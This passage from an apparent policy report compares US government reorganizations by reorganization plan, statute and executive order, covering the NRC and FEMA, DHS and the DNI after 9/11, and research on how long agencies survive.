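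Carter conceded part of this on May 5. His amendments, published by the White House (1980), added four senior posts to the list of appointments that needed the commission's approval and required the chairman to keep the other members "fully and currently informed". The commission had also asked that a majority be able to take up any matter of agency business, but the final plan did not allow that, so the chairman's control over much of the staff remained a reasonable concern.

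Carter submitted the plan on March 27, 1980, a day before the first anniversary of the accident. The House voted down a resolution to reject it on May 30, and the plan met the last legal requirement on June 12. It was to take effect by October 1, about 18 months after the accident. Congress's review took 77 days, while the investigation and the White House's decisions took nearly a year. Salazar signed his order to split the offshore regulator 29 days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, without waiting for an inquiry to finish.

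### FEMA takes on nuclear emergencies

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also began as a reorganization plan, which Carter submitted in 1978 and put into effect through executive orders in 1979. GAO's *Emergency Preparedness Around Nuclear Facilities* (1979), published seven weeks after the accident, describes one of those orders, then still being prepared. The order would bring three agencies for civil defense, disaster aid and emergency planning into FEMA, while the NRC would keep its role in planning for nuclear accidents.

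Carter changed that division of work on December 7, 1979, when he put FEMA in charge of emergency planning outside the plants. He told it to review the plans of every state with an operating reactor by June 1980. FEMA set up a Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program to do this, and the program covers what state and local governments do beyond the plant's boundary. The Kemeny Commission had wanted to go further and recommended that no new plant receive an operating license until FEMA had approved the state's emergency plan.

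The president's directive did not change the NRC's licensing duties. In February 1980 Ahearne wrote to the White House budget office that the NRC still had to review state and local plans where they were relevant to a license. People could challenge those plans in licensing cases regardless of what FEMA had concluded. He asked for the reorganization plan to clarify the two agencies' roles, but its final text does not mention FEMA.

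### How the default was reversed

The 1983 ruling that cast doubt on the older plans was *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case. The Supreme Court held that Congress could change people's legal rights and duties only if both chambers passed a measure and presented it to the president. The ruling removed the check that had made Congress willing to let plans take effect by default.

The president's authority to submit plans had already expired in April 1981, so *Chadha* did not end it. In 1984, Congress ratified the earlier plans and wrote a new procedure, under which a plan would take effect only if both chambers passed a joint resolution approving it and the president signed the resolution. Limits on committee time, debate and amendments would still make this easier than passing an ordinary bill.

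No president has used the 1984 procedure, and Ronald Reagan had almost no chance to. The authority expired on December 31, 1984, and a president could submit a plan only while Congress was in session. The Senate adjourned the day after the bill passed and did not return until January 3.

### What the plans left behind

Several agencies created by reorganization plan still exist, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, both from 1970, and the Drug Enforcement Administration, from 1973. Congress ratified their founding plans by statute in 1984, so a later president cannot revoke those plans as he could an executive order.

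FEMA has also survived, but only partly because of the 1978 plan, since Congress rewrote much of the agency's legal basis after Hurricane Katrina. In July 2026, a House committee heard testimony for a bipartisan bill to overhaul the agency (Newhouse, 2026, *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers*).

The NRC chairman's emergency powers have lasted more than 46 years. The commission's regulations, as published by FindLaw, still trace them to the 1980 plan. Congress has since added a requirement, found in the U.S. Code, that a chairman who starts using the powers notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within a day.

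The commission's independence has proved less secure than the chairman's powers. In February 2025 Donald Trump ordered independent regulators to submit their regulatory decisions to the White House before making them final, and in May he ordered a reform of the NRC. With the February order he openly sought influence over the whole agency, whereas the commissioners in 1980 had feared White House influence through the chairman. Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the commission was never wholly independent and that this need not be a problem.

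These reorganizations were also difficult to carry out, even with a secure legal basis. GAO's *The President's Reorganization Authority* (1983) found that officials spent a lot of time deciding what to reorganize but little on planning how to do it. The new bodies then had serious start-up problems.

### Attempts to bring it back

Reagan asked Congress to renew the authority in 1985, without success. George W. Bush asked for permanent authority after September 11. In 2004 the House passed a version limited to intelligence agencies, but negotiators removed it from the final bill. Barack Obama asked for the authority in 2012, hoping to merge six trade and business agencies.

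At a Senate hearing on Obama's proposal, the committee's senior Republican pointed out that Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security and reformed the intelligence agencies through ordinary legislation. An administration official answered that a crisis had prompted the Homeland Security law, so it did not show that Congress could reorganize the government in normal times. That reply weakens the argument that reorganization plans are needed after a disaster, though Congress's failure to pass an offshore drilling law in 2010 shows that a crisis does not always lead to legislation.

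The latest attempt began on February 13, 2025, when Representative James Comer and Senator Mike Lee, both Republicans, introduced matching bills, H.R. 1295 and S. 583. Lee's office says that Congress would have to approve a plan by joint resolution within 90 days, and that opponents could not filibuster it, so a simple majority in the Senate would be enough. The 1984 procedure also required approval by both chambers.

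The bills would greatly widen what a plan could contain. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* would let plans abolish whole departments, independent regulators, enforcement functions and statutory programs. It would also forbid any plan that increased the total number of federal workers or federal spending. A president who wanted to enlarge a safety regulator after an accident would have to make cuts elsewhere in the same plan. The bill also keeps the restriction that a plan cannot give an agency a function that existing law does not expressly authorize.

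Comer argues that the government has grown too large and that a guaranteed vote would help improve it. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2025), he denied that the bill was an "unprecedented power grab". Supporters of renewal have long considered the ordinary legislative route too slow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Reorganization Authority*. Connolly (2025), then the committee's senior Democrat, called the bill a "Trojan Horse" for dismantling agencies. He objected that members could not amend a plan and would have to accept or reject a large package of cuts as a whole. Federal employee unions similarly told Congress in 2003 that a fast-track vote would leave the public no chance to work out differences.

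The history partly supports each side. Comer's procedure would give Congress more control than it had before 1984, when plans could take effect without a vote. But Connolly was right that the bill would remove limits in the most recent law, although the ban on abolishing statutory programs dates only from 1977. From 1945 until then, a plan could abolish an agency's functions.

The House committee approved H.R. 1295 by 23 votes to 20 in March 2025 and sent it to the full House on January 27, 2026. In June, wtfvote.us' *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* still listed that as the bill's latest action. S. 583 went to a Senate committee when Lee introduced it, and the Congressional Research Service had recorded no further progress by December 2025. Both bills would renew the authority only through December 31, 2026. If Congress passed either one in the last weeks of the year, the president would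 have little more time to use the authority than Reagan had in 1984.

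## How the Homeland Security Department and the Director of National Intelligence became law

Congress responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, with two large changes to the government's structure. The reorganization plan procedure was no longer available, so Congress made both changes by ordinary statute. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 combined 22 agencies in a new department. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the country's intelligence agencies. President George W. Bush signed executive orders before each act, but existing statutes limited how much the orders could change.

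### Tom Ridge's White House office

On October 8, twenty-seven days after the September 11 attacks, President Bush signed *Executive Order 13228* (2001). The order set up an Office of Homeland Security in the Executive Office of the President to "develop and coordinate" a national strategy against terrorism. Tom Ridge resigned as governor of Pennsylvania to run it. He began with a dozen aides and $25.5 million from an emergency fund that Congress had approved after the attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2004). By mid-December he planned a staff of 186, including 170 on loan from other agencies.

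Ridge had little power over the agencies he was supposed to coordinate. He could review their budgets and tell the White House budget office how much he believed they needed, but the order did not specify what would happen if that office disagreed. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that he tried to change any agency's budget. At his first press conference he acknowledged that he had no tactical or operational authority.

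He did solve some specific problems. He kept a Coast Guard cutter in New York harbor at the governor's request, and he found money for the Postal Service to buy equipment to irradiate mail contaminated with anthrax. His larger plans met more resistance. In late December 2001 his aides proposed a single border security agency, and officials from five Cabinet departments were among those who opposed it. The Pentagon suspended air patrols over New York without consulting him. A Pentagon official explained, "We don't tell the Office of Homeland Security about recommendations, only about decisions."

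The White House later argued, in *The Department of Homeland Security*, that Bush had used his "maximum legal authority" to create the office. That is doubtful for Ridge's power to coordinate, since Bush could have given him a stronger mandate and backed him more openly in disputes. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization by executive order and authorized its head, James Byrnes, to issue directives that federal agencies had to carry out. Officials soon regarded Byrnes as second only to the president on the home front.

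Even a stronger executive order would not have let Ridge merge the border agencies. Congress had given Roosevelt wartime power to move functions from one agency to another, but Bush had no equivalent power, as the Justice Department confirmed in its 2002 advice on border control.

### The dispute over testimony

Ridge was a presidential assistant, so the Senate did not have to confirm him. Presidents have usually resisted demands that such assistants testify before Congress. The administration saw this as an advantage. According to the Wilson Center, Ridge could see the president several times a day and respond to threats without waiting for Congress, and budget director Mitch Daniels argued that the alternative was a war on terrorism run "by a committee of 535 people".

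In early 2002 Senators Robert Byrd and Ted Stevens, the senior Democrat and Republican on the committee that controls federal spending, asked Ridge to testify about Bush's request for $38 billion for domestic security. Ridge refused. The White House argued that he had no operational or budgetary authority and that Congress could not compel a presidential adviser to appear (Fox News, *Byrd Renews Effort for Ridge to Testify*). Ridge offered an informal public meeting instead. Byrd replied in *Senator Byrd's letter to Homeland Security Director Tom Ridge* (2002) that the offer raised concerns about the Senate's "institutional prerogatives".

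Some Republicans were also unhappy. Senator Charles Grassley thought Bush was right about the Constitution but would be "better off" letting Ridge testify, according to Government Executive's *Dems continue to rap Ridge for failure to testify on Hill* (2002). In the House, the Republican chairman of the subcommittee that funded the president's offices asked Ridge to appear. Ridge's refusal put those offices' funding at risk, and he then offered an informal session. Members were already reluctant to give much money to an office whose duties the president could rewrite with another order.

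To explain why Ridge need not testify, White House officials had to emphasize how little authority he had, which was also his critics' main complaint. On April 11 Daniels told a Senate committee that Bush might eventually support a department. Twelve days later Daniels, Ridge, the White House chief of staff and the White House counsel began secretly drafting a plan for one.

### A much larger department

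Senators Joseph Lieberman and Arlen Specter introduced a bill for a homeland security department on October 11, 2001, three days after Bush's order. Lieberman's committee approved an expanded version in May 2002. Bush announced his own plan on June 6 and sent Congress a bill on June 18.

Bush's bill would have transferred about two dozen agencies and programs and almost 170,000 employees, far more than the roughly 119,500 employees under Lieberman's Senate bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003). Bush argued in the proposal, published by Government Executive (2002), that no agency had homeland security as its primary mission. The Department of Homeland Security later estimated that the work had been spread over more than 40 agencies and 2,000 appropriations accounts.

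Neither Bush nor a department head could have carried out this merger by order. The Customs Service belonged to the Treasury, the Coast Guard to the Transportation Department, and the immigration service to the Justice Department, while FEMA was independent. Each had its own statutory duties and funding. Salazar's later order, by contrast, stayed within one department. The old reorganization plan procedure would not have helped Bush either, because its last version prohibited plans that created a new department.

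House leaders sent the bill to the committees that oversaw the affected agencies, and several of these committees tried to keep the agencies where they were. The transportation committee wanted to leave out the Coast Guard and FEMA. The judiciary committee would have moved only one FEMA office, and it wanted the Secret Service to go to the Justice Department. A special committee under Majority Leader Dick Armey had the final say and kept most of Bush's plan. The House passed the bill on July 26 by 295 votes to 132, 50 days after Bush's announcement.

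### The fight over employees' rights

The Senate, where Democrats had a narrow majority, began debating the bill on September 3. By then most senators supported some kind of department, and the main dispute was over its employees' rights.

Bush wanted the secretary and the government's personnel office to design a new system for hiring, pay and performance management. He argued that a department fighting terrorism needed to move and reward people more quickly than civil service law allowed. Lieberman's version kept existing civil service protections and collective bargaining rights. His supporters worried that managers would use the new flexibility to hire for political reasons or weaken unions. Federal law already let the president exclude an agency from collective bargaining by order if its main work involved national security, and the two sides also argued about whether to limit that power.

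Neither side could get the 60 votes needed to end debate. Votes to end debate on Lieberman's version failed four times, and on October 1 a vote on a version close to Bush's failed too. Bush told the Senate that "anything less than that is a bill I cannot accept." Congress left for the November elections without enacting a law.

Republicans won control of both chambers. When the old Congress returned on November 12, Democrats clearly would not get a better deal by waiting for the new one to meet in January. Armey introduced a compromise that gave Bush many of the personnel powers he wanted. The House passed it the next day, and the Senate approved the final measure 90 to 9 on November 19. Bush signed it on November 25.

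The Senate spent much of the 77 days between opening debate and passing the bill on the personnel fight, yet the result was less decisive than either side might have expected. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected important parts of the department's new labor rules because they failed to preserve collective bargaining, which the Act required.

### What the Homeland Security Act changed

Most of the Act moved existing functions, and Bush described his plan as a consolidation of current programs. But Congress also made several changes that an executive order could not have made. The Act gave the new secretary legal authority over the agencies, allowed the department to deviate from some civil service rules, and exempted from the Freedom of Information Act information about critical infrastructure that companies shared voluntarily.

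The Homeland Security Act also codified the Homeland Security Council, a group of senior officials that Bush had created in the October 2001 order. But the House had rejected an amendment to give Ridge's office a statutory basis, and when Ridge became secretary on January 24, 2003, many of the office's functions moved to the new department with him. House appropriators wrote that summer that it was "not clear what work remains" for the office, and the president's next budget did not mention it. Nobody formally abolished the office, but by March 2004 the Congressional Research Service considered it dormant.

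### The cost of the bargain

The department took in whole agencies, including work unrelated to terrorism, such as the Coast Guard's marine safety programs and the Secret Service's counterfeiting investigations. Neither Bush's proposal nor the main bills in Congress used a definition of homeland security to decide what to include. The management structure was also awkward, because the heads of four large directorates, the Coast Guard and the Secret Service all appeared to report directly to the secretary, along with about 26 other officials.

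Dara Kay Cohen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast, in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), try to explain why Bush accepted a department he had opposed and then made it so large. They think he changed his mind partly to avoid losing to Congress on a major issue. They also argue that the department's size served domestic goals. Bush gave agencies new security duties while promising that the reorganization would not increase spending, so the agencies had to take money and staff from older work such as environmental protection. They think this also damaged some of the government's security work.

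The three scholars rely on three pieces of evidence. The administration pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its own aides had identified security risks in the merger. Legislators and agency employees recognized at the time that the agencies' older duties might suffer. The White House also considered adding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, a proposal the scholars find hard to explain on security grounds alone.

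Their best example is the Coast Guard, which Cuéllar examines in *Running Aground* (2007). After September 11, the Coast Guard spent 43 percent fewer hours enforcing marine safety and 64 percent fewer on environmental protection than it had before. Its annual spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. The Act contained language protecting the Coast Guard's other missions, but Cuéllar argues that the secretary's broad authority over the department weakened that protection.

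These figures do not show that the merger caused the decline. The Coast Guard reported the fall in hours while it was still moving into the department, so the attacks probably caused much of it. The service had begun escorting ships and guarding ports well before Congress passed the law. The later fall in spending is better evidence for the three scholars' argument, though any administration would have faced pressure to put security first.

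Their claim about Bush's motives is harder to support. They concede that historians will have to judge how far he and his advisers set out to weaken older programs. The Congressional Research Service offers more ordinary reasons for moving whole agencies. Separating security work from everything else might have required extra administrative staff, and both parties wanted to finish before that Congress ended. A promise not to increase spending could also have been meant to win over Republicans who disliked the idea of a new department.

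Reorganization plans, like statutes, can produce awkward designs. Dwight Eisenhower used one to create the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1953. Oveta Culp Hobby, who drafted it, kept it as simple as possible so that Congress would not reject it. She left some legal powers with the Surgeon General and the Commissioner of Education, and the secretary then had trouble controlling the department. The need for Congress's consent also affected the design of the 2002 statute, though in that case Congress added details to get enough votes.

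Congress expected to revisit the Homeland Security Department's structure. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Reorganization* calls it "the product of legislative compromises" and notes that legislators and officials planned to monitor the department with later adjustments in mind. The absence of the CIA and nearly all of the FBI was already an obvious and large omission, since critics thought poor intelligence was the main reason the government had failed to prevent the attacks.

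### Interim orders for intelligence

Harry Truman created the post of Director of Central Intelligence in 1946, and Congress wrote it into the National Security Act a year later. The director ran the CIA and was supposed to coordinate the other intelligence agencies, many of which belonged to the Defense Department. Laurie West Van Hook, a historian at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, writes that the CIA's directors tended to concentrate on that agency because the law gave them little control over the others. About 20 commissions and panels studied the intelligence agencies between 1947 and 2004. One called for a director of national intelligence as early as 1971.

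Bush and Congress established the 9/11 Commission by statute in November 2002. Its report of July 22, 2004, recommended a national intelligence director who would not also run the CIA, and a National Counterterrorism Center to combine information about threats. John Kerry, who was running against Bush for president, endorsed all the recommendations the same day. Bush's senior national security officials had not discussed intelligence reform when they met two days earlier, but they did at their next meeting. The attorney general compared reform in wartime to "surgery while galloping on a horse".

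For several weeks officials debated whether executive orders would be enough. The National Security Act already gave the Director of Central Intelligence some authority over the other agencies, though earlier directors had rarely used it fully, so firm presidential backing might have made new legislation unnecessary. Some officials doubted that an order could revive powers that agencies had ignored for decades. The White House chief of staff wanted any orders finished before the Republican convention in early September.

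Bush signed four executive orders on August 27, 2004, 36 days after the 9/11 Commission reported. The Federal Register (2004) lists them as covering civil liberties, the counterterrorism center, intelligence management and the sharing of terrorism information. The most important was *Executive Order 13355* (2004), which relied partly on the National Security Act. It required the Director of Central Intelligence to prepare a combined intelligence budget, set priorities for collecting intelligence, and approve the choice of other agency heads.

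The White House described these as interim powers, to last until Congress created a national intelligence director. It admitted in its fact sheet, *President Issues New Orders to Reform Intelligence* (2004), that the orders "strain the limits of his authority". Bush could strengthen the existing director's role in coordinating the agencies, but he could not split the post in two, because the National Security Act gave both jobs to one person. He also could not give that person control of money and staff that Congress had assigned to the Secretary of Defense.

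### The Pentagon and the budget

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had told the commission in March 2004 that there might be ways to strengthen intelligence, "but centralization is most certainly not one of them." His department stood to lose the most, because a director with full control over intelligence budgets could cut money from the agencies that ran spy satellites and intercepted communications, and military commanders relied on both.

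General James Clapper and General Michael Hayden, who ran two of those agencies, wanted to go further than Bush. They privately proposed moving the Pentagon's main intelligence agencies out of the Defense Department to give the new director real power. Rumsfeld found out and reprimanded them over lunch, according to *Blinking Red* (2014), The American Interest's review of a book by Michael Allen, who had worked on the bill for the White House. The generals never made their proposal public.

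The most effective opponent in Congress was Duncan Hunter, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, whose son was serving in the military. He warned that an intelligence director might interfere between the defense secretary and commanders in the field. He gave the example of troops under fire in Fallujah who needed a satellite overhead (The Washington Times, 2004). Hunter persuaded General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to write a letter describing the risks. Similar letters from senior defense officials to the committee's chairmen had helped kill intelligence bills in 1992 and 1996.

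This time the tactic weakened the bill but did not stop it. Families of people killed on September 11 lobbied hard for it, and Bush had publicly promised reform during his campaign. In a December 6 letter to congressional leaders (2004), he urged Congress to pass a bill that week with "full budget authority" for the director while "preserving the chain of command" within departments. The final negotiations were partly about whether the bill should say that the director would not "abrogate" the chain of command, instead of "compromise" it. Vice President Dick Cheney had to decide whether he could accept "abrogate" and whether he could persuade Hunter to accept it too. Congress passed the bill that week, and Bush signed it on December 17.

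### A director with limited powers

The 2004 Act separated the intelligence director from the CIA and required Senate confirmation for the new post. It also codified the counterterrorism center that Bush had created in August and set up a board to protect privacy and civil liberties. A later president could not undo any of these changes with another order.

The director received much less budget authority than the commission had wanted. The Congressional Research Service (2004) explained that the final bill gave the director "substantial authorities" over intelligence budgets but no operational control over the agencies' activities. The director would prepare the national intelligence budget, but would need a department head's consent to move more than $150 million or 5 percent of the department's national intelligence funds, whichever was lower, out of that department in a year.

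Robert Gates, a former CIA director, declined to become the first Director of National Intelligence. Mike McConnell, the second, told senators in 2008 that the Act had made him a "coordinator" or "integrator" rather than a director who could give orders. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV replied that negotiators had left some issues "ambiguous or unresolved" because the House and Senate could not agree. In *The Disaster after 9/11* (2006), the sociologist Charles Perrow blamed Pentagon and congressional interests for thwarting the reorganization.

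Political scientist Amy Zegart had described an earlier version of the same problem in *Flawed by Design* (1999), where she argued that the CIA was weak from the start because the military services had protected their own intelligence work when the government created the agency in 1947. In a 2005 article, later expanded into the book *Spying Blind*, she counted 340 recommendations for improving intelligence in studies published between 1991 and 2001. Agencies and Congress had fully carried out only 35. She took this as evidence that intelligence agencies had failed to adapt to terrorism, partly because reform threatened powerful interests.

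Joshua Rovner and Austin Long disputed her analysis in the journal *International Security* in 2006. Counting unused recommendations has a weakness, since an agency that ignores bad advice has not failed to adapt. Her argument about design is easier to test against the 2004 Act, and it holds up fairly well. Hunter and the Pentagon protected the defense secretary's authority much as the military services had in 1947.

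But the compromise is defensible on its merits. Soldiers did depend on the agencies the new director would oversee, so Hunter's worry about divided command was not just an excuse to protect the Pentagon's budget. Supporters also hoped the vague wording would let the director's powers grow, and Bush did strengthen the role by executive order in 2008.

### How long the laws took

Both statutes became law less than six months after the proposal or report that led directly to them. They seem to support the view that legislation takes years only if the time is counted from the September 11 attacks.

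| Change | Signed | Days after the attacks | Days after the proposal or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order creating Ridge's office | October 8, 2001 | 27 | 18 |
| Statute creating the Transportation Security Administration | November 19, 2001 | 69 | Fewer than 69 |
| Homeland Security Act | November 25, 2002 | 440 | 172 |
| Interim intelligence orders | August 27, 2004 | 1,081 | 36 |
| Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act | December 17, 2004 | 1,193 | 148 |

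The intelligence orders also took a long time. Bush could have signed them at any time after September 11, but he waited nearly three years, until the 9/11 Commission had reported and his opponent had endorsed its recommendations. Congress then passed its law within four months of the orders. Most of the 1,193 days went by before the commission reported, so the legislative process accounts for only a small part of the delay.

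The shorter figures make Congress look somewhat faster than it was. Lieberman introduced his first bill 410 days before Bush signed the Homeland Security Act, and the White House resisted the idea for much of that time. A commission led by two former senators had recommended a homeland security agency in early 2001, before the attacks. Members of Congress had also introduced intelligence bills before the 9/11 Commission reported, but none had passed. *Evolution of Intel Reform*, an insider's account, argues that large organizational changes in the United States happen in "evolutions, not revolutions". Once the president supported them, both laws passed quickly, each just after an election.

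Congress can act quickly on a narrower question, as it did when it created the Transportation Security Administration. Before September 11, airlines hired private contractors to screen passengers. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which Bush signed 69 days after the attacks, gave that job to the new agency, within the Transportation Department. Bush could not have created this new federal responsibility by reorganizing existing offices.

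That bill was also contentious. The Senate passed its version unanimously in October, but House Republicans wanted to keep private screeners, with federal supervision. The two chambers compromised on federal screeners at nearly all airports and contractors at five test sites. They probably agreed more easily because the public already wanted better airport security and the bill took no function away from another Cabinet department. Bush moved the agency into the Homeland Security Department in 2003 under the new Act.

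All three of these bills passed, so they are little help in estimating how often Congress fails to act. The House passed the CLEAR Act 101 days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, faster than it acted on homeland security, but the bill died in the Senate. Someone planning for a future disaster would need to consider both how long a successful bill takes and the chance that no bill will pass.

### From signature to working organization

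The Homeland Security Act took effect on January 24, 2003, 60 days after Bush signed it. Most of the agencies transferred on March 1, 96 days after the signing. Congress had required a plan for the transfers within 60 days, and Bush submitted the *Department of Homeland Security Reorganization Plan* (2002) on the day he signed the Act.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence took a little longer to start. Bush nominated John Negroponte, then ambassador to Iraq, as its first director in February 2005, and the office began work on April 22, 126 days after Bush signed the law creating it. The Transportation Security Administration took over airport screening 90 days after its own law was signed, but needed a year to put federal screeners in almost every commercial airport.

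Ridge's office had begun work within days, though with few staff. Most of the Homeland Security Department's agencies were in place 536 days after the September 11 attacks. That was only a week longer than Salazar's new offshore bureaus took after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, even though Bush had to get a statute through Congress first.

The similarity comes partly from what each reorganization involved. Most agencies that joined the Homeland Security Department could bring their existing staff, offices and managers, and Congress left much of the work of combining them for later. The Interior Department, by contrast, first had to separate staff who worked together. GAO added the Homeland Security Department's transformation to its High-Risk List in January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved.

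## How long bodies created by order last compared with bodies created by statute

A statute is harder to undo than an order, so a body created by statute should last longer. Single cases are a poor test of this, since the Interior Department's separation of offshore leasing from safety lasted 16 years under a secretarial order, longer than many statutory agencies last. Political scientists have therefore tracked several hundred federal agencies, from their creation until they closed or the data ended, to see how long they usually last.

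### What a termination rate measures

A termination rate is the share of existing bodies that end in a given year. If 100 agencies are open in January and four of them close by December, the rate is 4 percent. Small differences in this rate compound. At 5 percent a year, 95 percent of bodies survive the first year, 95 percent of those survive the second, and about 44 percent of the original bodies are still open after 16 years. At 2 percent a year, about 72 percent are still open after 16 years.

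| Years since creation | Still open at 5% a year | Still open at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 4 | 81% | 92% |
| 8 | 66% | 85% |
| 16 | 44% | 72% |
| 50 | 8% | 36% |

These two rates are illustrative. The best starting point for a published figure is David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). Lewis used the government's official directory to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251, or 59 percent, had ended by the end of 1997. The article gives the share as 62 percent, which does not match its own counts. His main analysis covers 6,477 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency existing for one year), so about 3.9 percent of agencies ended in an average year. If that rate were constant, a little over half would survive 16 years.

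The rate changes as agencies age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalyzed 398 of these agencies, leaving out those meant to be temporary, and found that the risk starts low, peaks and then declines. Their simplest estimate puts the peak at about five years, and some of their other models put it as late as 12. They argue that politicians learn about an agency mostly through rare failures and scandals, and wait for such evidence before acting because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo. An agency that gets through this period has probably given them little reason to close it.

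### Four ways to create an agency

Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, sorted 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995 by the instrument that founded them.

| | Statute | Executive order | Secretarial order | Reorganization plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies created | 180 | 43 | 172 | 30 |
| Average years lasted | 17.6 | 8.8 | 12.1 | 18.6 |
| Had its own line in the budget | 70.8% | 41.9% | 48.5% | 86.7% |
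| Leaders served fixed terms | 31.2% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |

Agencies founded by statute lasted twice as long on average as those founded by executive order. But many agencies were still open when the data ended, and the averages count only their years up to that point. An agency that opened in 1990 and never closed counts as having lasted about seven years. This lowers the averages, and it probably makes agencies founded by reorganization plan look more durable relative to the others. Presidents submitted no reorganization plans after 1980, so all of those agencies opened well before the data ended.

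Survival analysis corrects for this by treating the age of an agency that still exists as a minimum for how long it will last. Using this method, Lewis estimated in 2002 that a statutory agency was about half as likely to end in any given year as one created by executive action, which includes both kinds of order as well as reorganization plans. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) reports that a statute raised an agency's chance of lasting 15 years by 10 to 15 percentage points and its chance of lasting 50 years by 20 to 30 points.

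Carpenter and Lewis's estimates imply that an agency founded by statute has a yearly risk of termination about 65 percent lower than one founded by executive order. The risk is 57 percent lower for an agency founded by reorganization plan and 32 percent lower for one founded by secretarial order, though the 32 percent difference is only just distinguishable from zero. A statutory agency therefore has about half the yearly risk of one founded by secretarial order.

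Location is a likely reason that bodies created by a secretary's order last longer than those created by a president's. Howell and Lewis found that presidents placed nearly half of the agencies they founded by executive order in the Executive Office of the President, as George W. Bush did with Tom Ridge's homeland security office. A new president has good reason to rearrange that office. Bureaus inside a department are less closely identified with one president.

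Statutory agencies account for about half of the agency-years in Carpenter and Lewis's data. If the overall termination rate is 3.9 percent a year and statutory agencies face half the risk of the others, their rate would be about 2.6 percent and the others' about 5.2 percent. No study reports those two numbers, and this rough calculation ignores other differences between the groups, but it suggests that the illustrative rates of 2 and 5 percent exaggerate the gap only somewhat.

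Lewis's finding contradicted the best-known earlier work, Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973. Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, and that there was no difference between those with and without a founding statute. Lewis pointed out that Kaufman's method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, which made agencies look more durable than they were.

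All of these agency data stop in the 1990s, so they don't include the Department of Homeland Security or the offshore bureaus. For much of the period, presidents could close statutory agencies through reorganization plans, so a statute may protect an agency better now than it did then.

### When is an agency dead?

Lewis did not count an agency as terminated if it only changed its name or moved whole to another department, so the AI Safety Institute's new name in 2025 would not count by itself. He did count an agency that lost its name, location and some of its functions together, even if most of its staff continued the same work elsewhere. For example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining functions to a new board in the Transportation Department.

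Libgober (2020) calls such definitions the key difficulty in the debate about agency survival. A scholar will find many agency deaths by asking whether the legal body still exists, but far fewer by asking whether the same people still do the same work. Lewis acknowledges that the government rarely gives up a function. His 59 percent therefore measures how often organizations end and is weak evidence of how often inspections or benefits stop.

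Some of the terminations in Lewis's data were victories for the agency's supporters. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration in 1973, it ended four smaller drug agencies, even though it was strengthening enforcement. Lewis counts these as terminations because he wants to know whether the original design lasted.

For some reforms, how long the body itself lasts is the right question. The 2026 merger of the offshore bureaus kept the inspections going but ended the separation, which was the purpose of the 2010 split.

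These data track whether agencies formally survived, not whether they still functioned. Carpenter and Lewis considered also counting agencies as terminated if budget cuts had left them effectively dead, but decided against it, partly because they thought such cases were rare and often led to formal termination anyway.

### How often presidents revoke orders

Other studies track how long the orders themselves last. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) examined revocations from 1937 to 2013 and found that an order's survival depends on its own features and on the later political climate. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended that work to nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021.

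Presidents had never revoked 74 percent of the non-ceremonial executive orders in the study. On average, an order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about three points higher if the president who signed the order had shared a party with Congress, perhaps because such presidents compromise less.

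Most executive orders create no body, many are routine, and others stay on the books long after anyone uses them, so it doesn't follow that three-quarters of the bodies created by order last indefinitely. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked at once more than 360 orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. These made up about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's original data. Lowande and Poznansky also found that survival models of executive orders give different answers depending on how researchers set them up, so they concentrated on the next presidential term.

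A simpler count suggests party matters less. According to Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders*, presidents reversed an average of 7.8 percent of orders per year after a change of party and 7.1 percent when the same party kept the White House. These averages mix important orders with trivial ones. Lowande and Poznansky's estimate is more informative because it accounts for the conditions under which a president signed each order.

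Revoking an order may also fail to reverse its effects. In 2015 Barack Obama ordered local police to return certain military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had destroyed much of the returned equipment, and in Michigan the National Guard had blown up old vehicles for target practice. Orders whose effects were hard to reverse were revoked at a rate of 21 percent, compared with 30 percent for other orders.

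Bodies created by order can entrench themselves in a similar way. John F. Kennedy founded the Peace Corps by executive order in 1961, after Republicans had dismissed the idea as a "juvenile experiment". By the time Congress took up a bill later that year to establish it in statute, the Peace Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries. *Persistent unilateral action* offers a theoretical model of how this can happen, in which an order strengthens a weak interest group and so softens later opposition.

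The Peace Corps also shows a weakness in the comparison between orders and statutes. Howell and Lewis list it among the agencies founded by executive order, although a statute has protected it for nearly all of its existence. The most successful bodies founded by order are probably the most likely to gain a statute. If so, they raise the average lifespan of bodies founded by order, and the data understate how vulnerable a body is while it depends on an order alone.

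### Is the statute the cause?

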